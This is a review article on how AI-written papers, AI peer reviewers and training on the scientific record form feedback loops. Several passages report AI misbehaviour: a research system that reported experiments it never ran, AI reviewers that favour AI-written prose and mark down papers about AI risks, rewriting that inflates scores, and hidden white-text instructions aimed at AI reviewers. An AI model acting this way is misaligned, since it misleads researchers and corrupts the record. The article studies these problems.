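# Feedback loops when AI systems both write and judge the scientific record

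## How AI-written papers reach AI reviewers and training data

Researchers now use AI to draft papers, some conferences use it to review them, and AI developers train new systems on published papers. This can create a feedback loop in which text that one AI system wrote becomes evidence that a later system cites, or the standard by which a later system judges. The loop runs through the scientific record, meaning the papers, preprints, reviews, citations and corrections that later researchers and AI systems draw on.

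A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before peer review. In peer review, independent experts read a submitted paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. A citation index, such as Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, is a searchable database of papers and the references between them. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a huge body of existing text. In retrieval, a program searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer, without changing those numbers.

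### One paper's way round the loop

Suppose a language model writes a machine-learning paper with one false claim, that a certain training trick halves the error rate on small datasets. Systems that write whole papers already exist. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one, the AI Scientist, which chains commercial language models together to go from idea to finished manuscript. It proposes research ideas, looks each one up in Semantic Scholar, and discards any that are too similar to existing work. It writes and runs the code for the experiments, tries to fix the code when it crashes, and takes notes on the results. Then it fills in a conference template section by section and searches Semantic Scholar again, for 20 rounds, writing out a reason for each work it might cite.

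The AI Scientist also has its own AI reviewer, a language model that reviews or scores papers, called the Automated Reviewer. It generates five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, then weighs them in a final pass and decides whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues tested it on real submissions whose outcomes they knew. On papers from 2025, too recent to have been in its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 percent, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for the humans, who erred mostly by rejecting papers that deserved acceptance. Rejected papers aren't necessarily false, but our imaginary paper would have a decent chance of being accepted.

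An AI-written paper might also get an AI reviewer at a real conference. At AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 22,977 papers each received one clearly labelled AI review, all within a day. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, notes that these reviews gave no score or recommendation, although senior committee members could consult them. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) reports that about one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey said an AI review had changed their evaluation. Many human reviewers also use AI tools on their own initiative.

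Suppose the paper passes review, or its authors post it as a preprint, which requires no review. Citation indexes then pick it up. A researcher later asks a literature tool about training on small datasets. OpenScholar, for example, retrieves papers from a large open-access collection and writes a synthesis of them. If the false claim appears in the answer and the researcher repeats it with a citation, the record holds two papers that make the claim, and the next search is a little more likely to find it. The AI Scientist also uses an index, so it could cite the paper or discard a new idea because the paper makes it look already done. The AAAI-26 review system had search tools, so an AI reviewer could also find a paper like this and use it to judge someone else's submission.

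AI-written papers can also reach AI systems through training data. Wang and colleagues give the example of Dolma, a text collection that includes tens of millions of scholarly papers and was used to train the language model OLMo. Reviews are used for training too. SPARK, a system that filters newly generated research ideas, learned to evaluate research from reviews on OpenReview, a site where several conferences publish them. An AI-written review of our paper could therefore help teach a later AI reviewer what to criticise and how harshly to score.

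Retrieval and citation form a fast loop that takes days to months, since a tool can find a preprint as soon as an index lists it. Training forms a slow loop that takes months to years, because developers have to collect the text, train a new model and release it. Errors are easier to correct in the fast loop because an index can drop or flag a retracted paper, and a reader who doubts a retrieved claim can usually open the source. A trained model has no list of papers to edit, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which information from one stage of training survived later rounds of adaptation. Only the slow loop risks model collapse, in which models trained on model output over successive generations lose rare cases and then accuracy.

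### How much AI writing there is

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). They built a detector that compares an abstract's wording with that of abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They counted an author as having adopted language models from the first paper the detector flagged. After that date, adopters' output rose relative to that of similar non-adopters by 36.2 percent on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8 percent on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

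Those figures are probably too high. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) identifies a problem with how adoption is dated. If a detector flagged one paper in ten at random, an author who posted one paper in a month would have a 10 percent chance of a flag, and an author who posted five would have a 41 percent chance, so "adoption" would tend to land in busy months. The month before, which serves as the baseline, would tend to be quiet because by definition it contains no flagged paper. If papers arrive at random around a steady average, this alone produces a lasting apparent rise of 11 percent. When Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find", they got an average rise of 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 from their version of the real detector.

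Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the artifact is real but too small to explain the whole rise. For authors flagged in 2023, one new test compared output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, so that the dating of adoption could not distort the baseline. Output rose by 17 percent, or by 25 percent with a stricter detector setting. The same comparison for years before ChatGPT showed roughly no change. A more cautious test, with future adopters in the control group, showed a rise of about 7 percent. The rise therefore looks real, but 7 to 25 percent is a safer range than 36 to 60 percent. This is still a correlation, because researchers choose whether and when to start using these tools. The data also stop before the much stronger models that followed.

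In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the AI Scientist's creators, put the cost of a passable, fully automated paper at around $140 and the time at 15 hours or less. Lu and colleagues picked three of the system's papers and submitted them unedited, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another major machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance at a workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions. The other two fell short. Lu and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had decided to do beforehand. Volume has grown since. Wang and colleagues describe a system called FARS that produced 166 complete papers in a public run. In 282 reviews covering 140 of them, the mean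 score was 3.17 on a similar scale, and only 11.4 percent of the papers averaged a 6.

Verma reports that AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, and that its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. In the programme chairs' own account, *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, Jenkins and Taylor (2026) report more than 30,000 abstracts at the start and nearly 26,000 papers that went on to get at least two human reviews. Some of that growth comes from the rapid expansion of AI research rather than from the use of language models. The link to AI writing is clearer at the journal *Organization Science*, one of the cases in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Submissions there rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT's release, with much of the increase among manuscripts that a commercial detector scored as heavily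 AI-assisted. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that such articles typically "sound better, but the underlying argument isn't quite there".

Checking AI output has not become easier as quickly as producing it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 percent of them said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years to later stages such as experiments and validation, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who save time, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking AI output. The scientists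 came from online panels, which may over-represent keen AI users.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why the amount of checking matters so much. It is an illustration and not a fitted model. Suppose that in each round of publishing a share b of submitted claims are new errors. Authors, human or AI, copy another share r from the record without checking. If a share f of the record is false, the copied claims bring in rf of old errors on top of the new ones. Let q be the share of false claims that pass review, and assume that all true claims pass. The false share of the next round is then about q(b + rf). It stops changing when it equals f, and solving f = q(b + rf) gives

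f = qb/(1 − qr).

With b = 2 percent, r = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the false share settles near 2.7 percent. Keep b at 2 percent but raise r to 0.9 and q to 0.95, and it settles near 13 percent. Authors make new mistakes at the same rate in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from old mistakes going round again. Weaker review alone (q = 0.95, r = 0.5) would give 3.6 percent, and more copying alone (q = 0.8, r = 0.9) would give 5.7 percent, so the two make each other worse. (The formula ignores the fact that rejecting claims shrinks the total. Allowing for that moves the 13.1 percent to 13.8 and barely touches the 2.7.)

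The damage would also appear slowly. If the record starts with no false claims, one round leaves 1.6 percent of claims false with the lower values of r and q and 1.9 percent with the higher ones. An audit could easily miss that difference. The record whose share of false claims approaches 13 percent takes between four and five rounds to reach half that level.

AI could raise or lower any of these numbers. For instance, a tool that opened and checked every cited source would lower r, while one that pasted in plausible summaries would raise it. Real values are hard to find. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing, the activities through which claims leave and re-enter the record, made up over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification,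 checking or revision of the output after about a third of requests. They may have checked other output outside the chat, which the logs can't show. The example leaves out retractions and later corrections, which would lower the false share.

### Exposure and closed loops

The evidence so far shows exposure, meaning that AI-written material is available to later systems, whether or not it changes what they do. Showing a closed loop also requires tracing how an AI-written item changes a later AI system, which then changes a later paper or review. Wang and colleagues searched the literature for evidence of both. They found good documentation that AI-written text and invented references enter the published record, and that later systems reuse papers and reviews for retrieval, training and evaluation. They found no complete path from one identified AI-made item, through a named system, to a changed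 paper, review or publication decision.

Some existing systems come close to a full feedback loop. Scientific Judge was trained on citation data to predict which research people prefer, and its judgments then served as the reward for training Scientific Thinker to propose new research ideas. The scientific record therefore influenced those ideas through Scientific Judge. But the ideas were tested mainly by other language models, and proposing an idea falls short of publishing a paper. No one has shown that removing a particular AI-written item from the inputs would have changed the ideas.

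The lack of evidence may be due more to gaps in record-keeping than to the absence of a loop. To trace a path, researchers would need to know which version of which paper went into which system, and Wang and colleagues ask for this kind of versioned record. Without it, researchers can't easily rule out coincidence. If our false claim about small datasets appeared in an AI-written paper one year and in a new model's answer two years later, the model might have learned it from the paper, or two similar models might have made the same mistake independently.

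## Four views of where the loop leads

Predictions about where the loop leads rest on assumptions and partial evidence, because no one has traced a path all the way around it. Some researchers expect errors to pile up as later papers and models copy them. Others expect research to narrow, even if every paper is correct. A third group thinks AI is speeding up an old problem, in which scientists earn rewards for publishing whether or not they discover anything. A fourth, more hopeful group expects science to filter out bad work, partly with the help of AI reviewers.

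### Errors accumulate

A false item stays in the scientific record until somebody removes it, and anyone can copy it in the meantime. The clearest case is the hallucinated reference, a language model's citation of a work that does not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million papers for such references and described two ways they could multiply.

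Invented references can spread through copying, because authors and software often build on the reference lists of earlier papers. Academic search engines can also make an invented work look real. Google Scholar may list it simply because a paper cites it, so a careful author who looks up the title finds an entry that seems to confirm it. Even the checking procedure that Zhao and colleagues used accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented work would pass once enough authors had copied it.

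The other is training on the same open-access papers. Zhao and colleagues write that "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations". A later model could then produce the invented title from memory, without finding it in a search. They infer this from how developers train models and from earlier work on model collapse. They did not test whether any model had learned an invented reference.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a separate audit of biomedical papers, argues that better models would not undo the damage. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), he calls the invented references "contamination" that "does not go away when the AI gets better". The worked example in the previous section partly supports him. If authors stopped making new errors (b = 0), the false share of each new round would be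 qr times that of the round before. It would take between four and five rounds to halve with heavy copying and weak review, and less than one round with less copying and stricter review. The old papers would remain, but new papers would repeat their errors less and less.

Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?"), that he came to the subject after using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. The chatbot added a reference that didn't exist. Topaz studies medical AI and knew to check the references, but he missed it, and the journal's editor queried it. He worries most about review articles, which summarise many studies. Systematic reviews draw on them and clinical guidelines draw on systematic reviews, so a fabrication in a review article could influence how doctors treat patients.

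The weak step in this argument is the assumption that a false reference leads to a false belief. Two research-integrity scholars, Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, distinguish references that a paper's conclusions depend on from references that are incidental. An invented citation in a sentence of background may mislead nobody. But Hosseini told Retraction Watch that invented references are only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly made up. Nobody can yet detect those reliably. If he is right, invented references are the easiest errors to count but the least important, and the case for accumulation depends on errors that are much harder to measure.

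### Research narrows

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe a danger that would remain even if AI made no mistakes. They sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle reads and summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses. A Surrogate generates data, for example by simulating study participants. A Quant analyses datasets too large or complex for people, and an Arbiter reviews papers or predicts which findings will replicate. Each role creates work for the others. Surrogates produce datasets that need Quants, and the extra papers that result need Arbiters to judge them and Oracles to summarise them.

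No scientist can know everything, so each relies on the expertise of others. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to rely on AI in the same way, because experiments show that people trust it more when a task seems objective or the workload is heavy. But people who rely on outside knowledge can mistake access to an explanation for understanding it. In several experiments, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated how much they themselves knew. Messeri and Crockett call such mistakes illusions of understanding. A scientist whose model predicts an outcome with 97 percent accuracy may believe she knows what causes that outcome, even though the model's success has little to do with the cause.

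Messeri and Crockett then borrow the idea of a monoculture from farming. A farmer who grows a single crop works efficiently, but one pest can destroy the whole harvest. In a scientific monoculture, many researchers depend on the same methods, tools or preferences and so make similar choices. They describe two kinds of monoculture.

In a monoculture of knowing, questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires similarly became more common than measures of actual behaviour because they are easy to put online. AI tools favour questions that researchers can turn into numbers, and prediction over explanation. A tool that leads to prominent papers spreads to teams that could not have built it. Those teams adopt its makers' decisions about what to measure and how, usually without realising that these were decisions.

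The result is what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth. Scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis, but they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Suppose psychologists start to study loneliness with simulated participants. Questionnaires work well with simulated participants, so hundreds of questionnaire studies appear, all competent and correct. Nobody spends a year in a care home watching who eats alone. Because the field is publishing more than ever, few people notice that this kind of observation is missing.

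A monoculture of knowers concerns the people doing the research. Scientists' backgrounds affect which questions they ask and which answers satisfy them. When nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared viewpoint for neutrality, and the mistake became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined them. AI tools reflect the viewpoints of their developers and training data. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will repeat the mistake by treating an Oracle or Arbiter as neutral or by assuming that a Surrogate can represent everyone. They call this an illusion of objectivity.

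Better models would not solve either problem and could make both worse, because scientists would trust them more and use them more widely. Careful use would not solve them either. If AI lets competent scientists publish faster, AI-led research will take up a growing share of the literature, even if it is done well. Messeri and Crockett do not oppose AI in research, and see little risk in using it for emails or for code that the scientist could have written. They also accept that new tools have always created fashions in research. They think AI is different because it could enter every stage of research at once, with a reputation for being more objective than people.

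Their argument is about what could happen, and they do not measure narrowing. Several of the experiments they rely on tested online participants or students, and scientists may behave differently in their own fields.

A simulation suggests that narrowing depends heavily on how the tools give advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates research teams that each make a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular animal model. How well one decision works depends on some of the others. In each round, a team can copy its most successful neighbour, change one decision within its own expertise, or ask an AI tool that can advise on only some of the decisions. When the tool gave every team the same advice, the teams usually settled on similar strategies too early and did worse in the long run. Uniform advice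 helped only if teams used it in moderation and the decisions it covered were fairly independent of the rest. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped in a much wider range of cases. But to get it, real teams would have to write down a lot of practical knowledge that they now leave unspoken.

### Rewards come apart from discovery

Publication was a poor measure of discovery long before language models. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath made an evolutionary argument that rewarding scientists for publications can spread weak research practices even if nobody cheats. If a sloppy method produces more papers, and scientists with more papers get the jobs, the method becomes more common whether or not anyone prefers it.

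In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) think AI is strengthening this pressure. They studied submissions to *Organization Science* as the journal's AI task force, and concluded that AI and publish-or-perish incentives together are producing "more rather than better research". To test the role of incentives, they used a ranking that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005, which ranks business schools by their publications in a list of leading journals. Some schools published much more in those journals afterwards, which suggests that they reward their staff for doing so. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar records before 2005. After ChatGPT's release, both total submissions and submissions with noticeable AI writing rose more at the schools that had responded to the ranking. The pattern was similar when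 they excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. However, schools don't announce their incentives, and Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of them noisy.

The most precise version of this view is a mathematical game. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors and reviewers as two groups of players. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, which may go unrecognised. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check. In both groups, people and AI systems can choose either strategy.

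An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance times the reward for it, minus the cost of the work. In the main numerical example, acceptance is worth 1, an acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.10 and an exploratory paper costs 0.20. The payoffs then depend on how reviewers behave:

| Author's choice | All reviewers careful | All reviewers use proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
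| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Exploratory work does better than acceptance-oriented work under careful review but worse under proxy review. If a share y of reviews use proxies, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is −0.1 + 0.4y, which becomes positive once y passes one quarter. Authors therefore start switching to acceptance-oriented work while most reviews are still careful.

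Reviewers weigh the time that proxies save them against how much they value getting the decision right. Acceptance-oriented authors add to the reviewing load, so reviewers save more time by skimming when there are more of these authors. If a share x of all authors is acceptance-oriented, the advantage of proxy review is −0.2 + 0.4x, which is positive when x exceeds one half.

Authors and reviewers each gradually shift towards whatever benefits them more. Liu and colleagues prove that when the two groups reinforce each other in this way, the community nearly always ends up in one of two stable states, depending on the starting mix. Either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors aim for acceptance and reviewers use proxies. Liu and colleagues tried 1,681 starting points with both groups adjusting at the same speed, and 532 led to careful review and the rest to proxy review.

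The difference would not show up in publication counts, because reviewers accept 65 percent of submissions in both states. But if an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value per submission drops from 0.65 to 0.39, a loss of 40 percent. Nobody can fix this alone, because an author who switches to exploratory work gets fewer papers accepted, and a reviewer who checks carefully does more work for too little reward.

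Faster writing with AI can push a healthy community into the bad state even if review starts out perfectly careful. Suppose AI lets an acceptance-oriented author submit two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one. Under careful review, the acceptance-oriented author now earns 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, while the exploratory author still earns 0.45. Exploratory authors switch to writing for acceptance, the reviewing load grows, and reviewers start to skim.

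Escaping the bad habit is expensive. In the original example, with one paper each, an outside body would have to pay for careful review of more than 75 percent of submissions, or reward careful reviewers by more than 0.2 each. A temporary reward can also work if it lasts long enough. When 80 percent of both groups started in the bad habit, a reward of 0.3 had to last 43 units of the model's time, and the community slid back if it stopped sooner.

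The numbers are made up for illustration, and Liu and colleagues present the game as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference. When they removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers' incentives, both starting points they tested led to careful review. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, the supposedly bad state would be better for science, at 0.78 per submission. How worrying the game is therefore depends on how AI reviewers judge papers and whether AI makes careful checking easier.

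### Science corrects itself

The hopeful view rests on the fact that AI-written papers add to the record without replacing what is already there. Older papers stay in the indexes and people keep running experiments, so later authors and models can still draw on human work. This premise is more likely to hold for the record as a whole than for any particular system, because developers choose the training data and search tools rank some papers above others.

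People and software can also filter out bad work. References are the easiest to check, since a program can look up every title. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to do this before peer review, and want indexes to attach warnings to flawed papers that show wherever the papers appear. Zhao and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about such tools, but only for catching references that don't exist. Checking whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for is much harder.

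AI might also supply scrutiny that people don't have time to provide. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *aiXiv*, argue that human review can't keep up with AI-generated research and that preprint servers lack strict quality control, so good AI-written work has no suitable place to be published. They present aiXiv, a publishing platform for AI and human scientists. An author submits a paper or research proposal, and a panel of language models, which can search Semantic Scholar for related work, reviews its novelty, soundness, clarity and feasibility. The author revises and resubmits, and another AI review can compare the two versions. The platform also scans for hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request for a positive review in white text. It publishes a submission if at least three of five AI reviewers vote to accept, and they judge papers by roughly the standard of a conference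 workshop.

Zhang and colleagues report that papers and proposals improved considerably over rounds of review and revision. Human reviewers could rarely offer that much feedback, and a flawed paper might get better before anyone cites it. But the vote protects the record only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of the five has a 30 percent chance of wrongly accepting a certain kind of bad paper. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of them accept it about 16 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel accepts it 30 percent of the time, the same as a single reviewer. Voting increases the error rate if each reviewer is independently wrong more than half the time. Five independent reviewers with the Automated Reviewer's 52 percent error rate on rejected papers would accept about 54 percent of them by majority vote.

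Human filters still work in at least one journal. Gartenberg and colleagues found that editors at *Organization Science* invited revisions from 3.2 percent of submissions with mostly AI-written abstracts, compared with 11.9 percent of those with little or no AI writing. The gap may reflect who relies heavily on AI more than the effect of AI itself, because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared submissions by the same author. They also doubt that the filter can last, since "the humans are getting tired".

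Science as a whole has changed less than feared. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that most trends in the language, structure and topics of papers continued after 2022 much as before. They see this as a sign that scientific culture is resilient. The "not yet" in the title is an important qualification, because their data end in 2025 and they find the speed at which language models are entering research concerning. We would also expect steady trends if the harm were real but slow, as in the worked example.

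### Where the views conflict

The three pessimistic views can all be true at once. A field could repeat one false claim across many topics, or publish only accurate papers on a single topic. Bad incentives could cause both problems, because an author who only wants a paper accepted has little reason to check references and good reason to choose a topic that reviewers will recognise.

The hopeful view can be right about errors but wrong about narrowing. A reference checker removes invented citations but doesn't widen the range of questions scientists ask. AI review could even make narrowing worse while reducing errors. If every journal used the same excellent AI reviewer, fewer errors would get through, but all journals would judge what counts as good science by one set of preferences.

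The sharpest disagreement is between Zhang and colleagues, who designed aiXiv, and Liu and colleagues, who devised the game. Both groups think that human reviewers are overloaded. Zhang and colleagues expect AI to make careful review easy, while Liu and colleagues fear that it will make superficial review easy. The game allows for either outcome. If AI made claims easier to verify, reviewers would save less time by skimming, and a flood of papers would weaken review less or not at all.

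Bekkerman and colleagues contradict Messeri and Crockett less than they first appear to. They measured topic diversity by how much papers overlap in their words and technical terms. A field could keep its full range of topics by that measure even if its researchers came to study them all in the same way.

These disagreements come down to factual questions:

1. Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers, or let unsound ones through?
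2. Do invented references enter the record, and do they stay there?
3. Can anyone reliably detect paper mills, the businesses that produce fraudulent or formulaic papers and sell authorship of them?
4. Do AI search tools pass false material on to the people who use them?
5. Does training on AI-written text make models worse, and does keeping human text in the mix prevent it?
6. Do AI reviewers trained on AI-written reviews judge more alike?
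7. Does AI narrow what scientists cite and study?
8. Can outside checks, such as experiments, replications and computer-checked proofs, correct the errors that AI authors and AI reviewers share?

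## Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written or unsound papers

In the worked example, errors build up faster when more false claims pass review. AI reviewers would let more of them pass if they missed flaws or scored AI-written papers higher than the content deserved. This matters only if AI does much of the reviewing, as it does at the big machine-learning conferences.

### How much reviewing AI does

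The best-known estimate of how many peer reviews are AI-generated comes from Pangram, which sells AI-detection software. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the company's detector on all the public reviews for ICLR 2026. The detector sorts texts into five grades, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022. It misclassified about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited and one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and classed none as fully AI-generated.

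Few of the 15,899 reviews are therefore likely to be purely human work. But reviews from 2022 can't show how well the detector distinguishes a fully generated review from a person's own notes that a model has completely rewritten. Some of the 21 percent may express a person's judgment in AI-written prose.

ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It warned in *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* (2025) that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The organisers then ran two detectors on every review. When both flagged a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. They treated a flag as one possible sign of a poor review. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review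 Process* explained that they didn't want to punish people who had used a model for the writing but had judged the paper sensibly.

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, was stricter. Some of its 2026 reviewers agreed not to use language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model did so anyway, in 795 reviews. ICML required authors to supply a reviewer in return for submitting, and it rejected 497 papers because the reviewer their authors had supplied broke this agreement.

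To catch reviewers who had promised not to use AI but did, ICML put an invisible watermark in each PDF. It led most language models to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A person checked every match, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000. The 795 reviews caught this way were about 1 percent of all reviews at the conference, far below the 21 percent Pangram reported for ICLR. But ICML checked only reviewers who had made the promise, and the watermark mostly caught those who had fed the PDF to a model and pasted in the answer.

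### An experiment with matched papers

In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which language models acted as both authors and reviewers. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and extracted their keywords. One model produced research ideas from those keywords, and another wrote them up in the ICLR template. A third model wrote three reviews of each paper, answered them on the authors' behalf, revised the scores and wrote the area chair's summary. A paper needed an average score of 6 out of 10 to be accepted.

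Li and colleagues first posted the work in October 2025 and have since repeated the reviews with newer models. All three reviewing models gave the AI-written papers higher scores:

| AI reviewer | Mean score, human-written | Mean score, AI-written | Accepted, human-written | Accepted, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
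| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The gaps in score are small, from 0.14 to 0.33 points, but many papers are close to the acceptance threshold. With Gemini, a gap of 0.14 points came with a difference of 24 percentage points in the acceptance rate.

The AI-written papers also described experiments that nobody had run. The research system predicted the results because running the experiments would have been expensive. To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues capped each claimed improvement at the one reported in the matching human paper. More than half of these papers still passed with every AI reviewer. Human reviewers might have accepted many of them too, since a reviewer who sees only a PDF can hardly tell whether an experiment took place.

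The AI-written papers might simply have been better, which would explain the gap without favouritism. To check, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most strongly preferred the AI-written paper, and had two people judge each pair without knowing who wrote what. The human-written paper won 17 of the 30 judgments, the AI-written one won 10, and three were ties. The human judges clearly disagreed with the AI reviewers, but a split of 17 to 10 could easily arise by chance. The result is also weak evidence about typical pairs, because Li and colleagues picked the most extreme ones, where the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong.

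In another test, they had a model rewrite human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the reported results. Papers that began with an average score of 5.69 averaged 5.94 after the model had rewritten 40 percent of their text, so the AI reviewers were responding to the prose.

The AI reviewers also scored papers about the risks or failures of AI models lower than papers that proposed new methods, a bias that seems unrelated to authorship. Li and colleagues paired papers of the two kinds that had received the same score from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the papers about risks and failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than their partners. Revision didn't reliably help. After five rounds, GPT-5.5's average score for a group of these papers had fallen from 5.00 to 4.75. Li and colleagues suspect that models trained to give positive, agreeable answers also prefer positive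 papers. Whatever the cause, this bias could hurt research that exposes errors, which self-correction depends on most.

### What rewriting does to a score

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested rewriting more thoroughly. They picked 60 ICLR 2026 submissions at random and had AI reviewers score them. A language model then rewrote each paper, with access to the AI review but no new experiments, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. The AI reviewers scored the new versions. Across 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all combinations.

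They call this "paper laundering" because it raises the score without improving the science. Most of the changes were to style. The rewritten papers contained more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". The edits that went beyond style mostly added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. A human reviewer who noticed these would have a reason to lower the score.

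A defender of AI reviewers could reply that clear writing deserves credit. Wang and colleagues make a related point in their survey. If a paper's score changes when its scientific content doesn't, the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but we can't tell from the change alone whether the reviewer is responding to clearer writing or to manipulation. To find out, human experts would have to score both versions blind. If they also scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher, it would be unfair to call the rewriting "laundering", because it would be ordinary editing.

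The rewritten papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues converted each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, then measured how close the lists were to one another. Average similarity rose about 6.5 percent, from 0.497 to 0.529. They report comparing 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers form only 1,770, so their significance test needs checking. The measure also mixes style with substance. If one model rewrote papers on unrelated subjects in its usual style, their similarity scores would rise even if their ideas were no more alike.

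AI reviews resemble one another too. In the same experiment, AI reviews of a single paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for ICLR's own reviews. The models also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. Among the real ICLR 2026 reviews, the difference in similarity was much smaller. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers scored 0.486, and the rest scored 0.467. If AI reviewers notice the same things, they will also tend to miss the same things, so a second AI reviewer helps less than a second human reviewer.

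### AI-written papers at real conferences

Experiments can show what AI reviewers are capable of, but authors and reviewers at a real conference mix their own work with a model's. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. From word frequencies, they estimated how much of each text came from a language model, and called it AI-assisted if the share was above 15 percent. The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 looked like favouritism:

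| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

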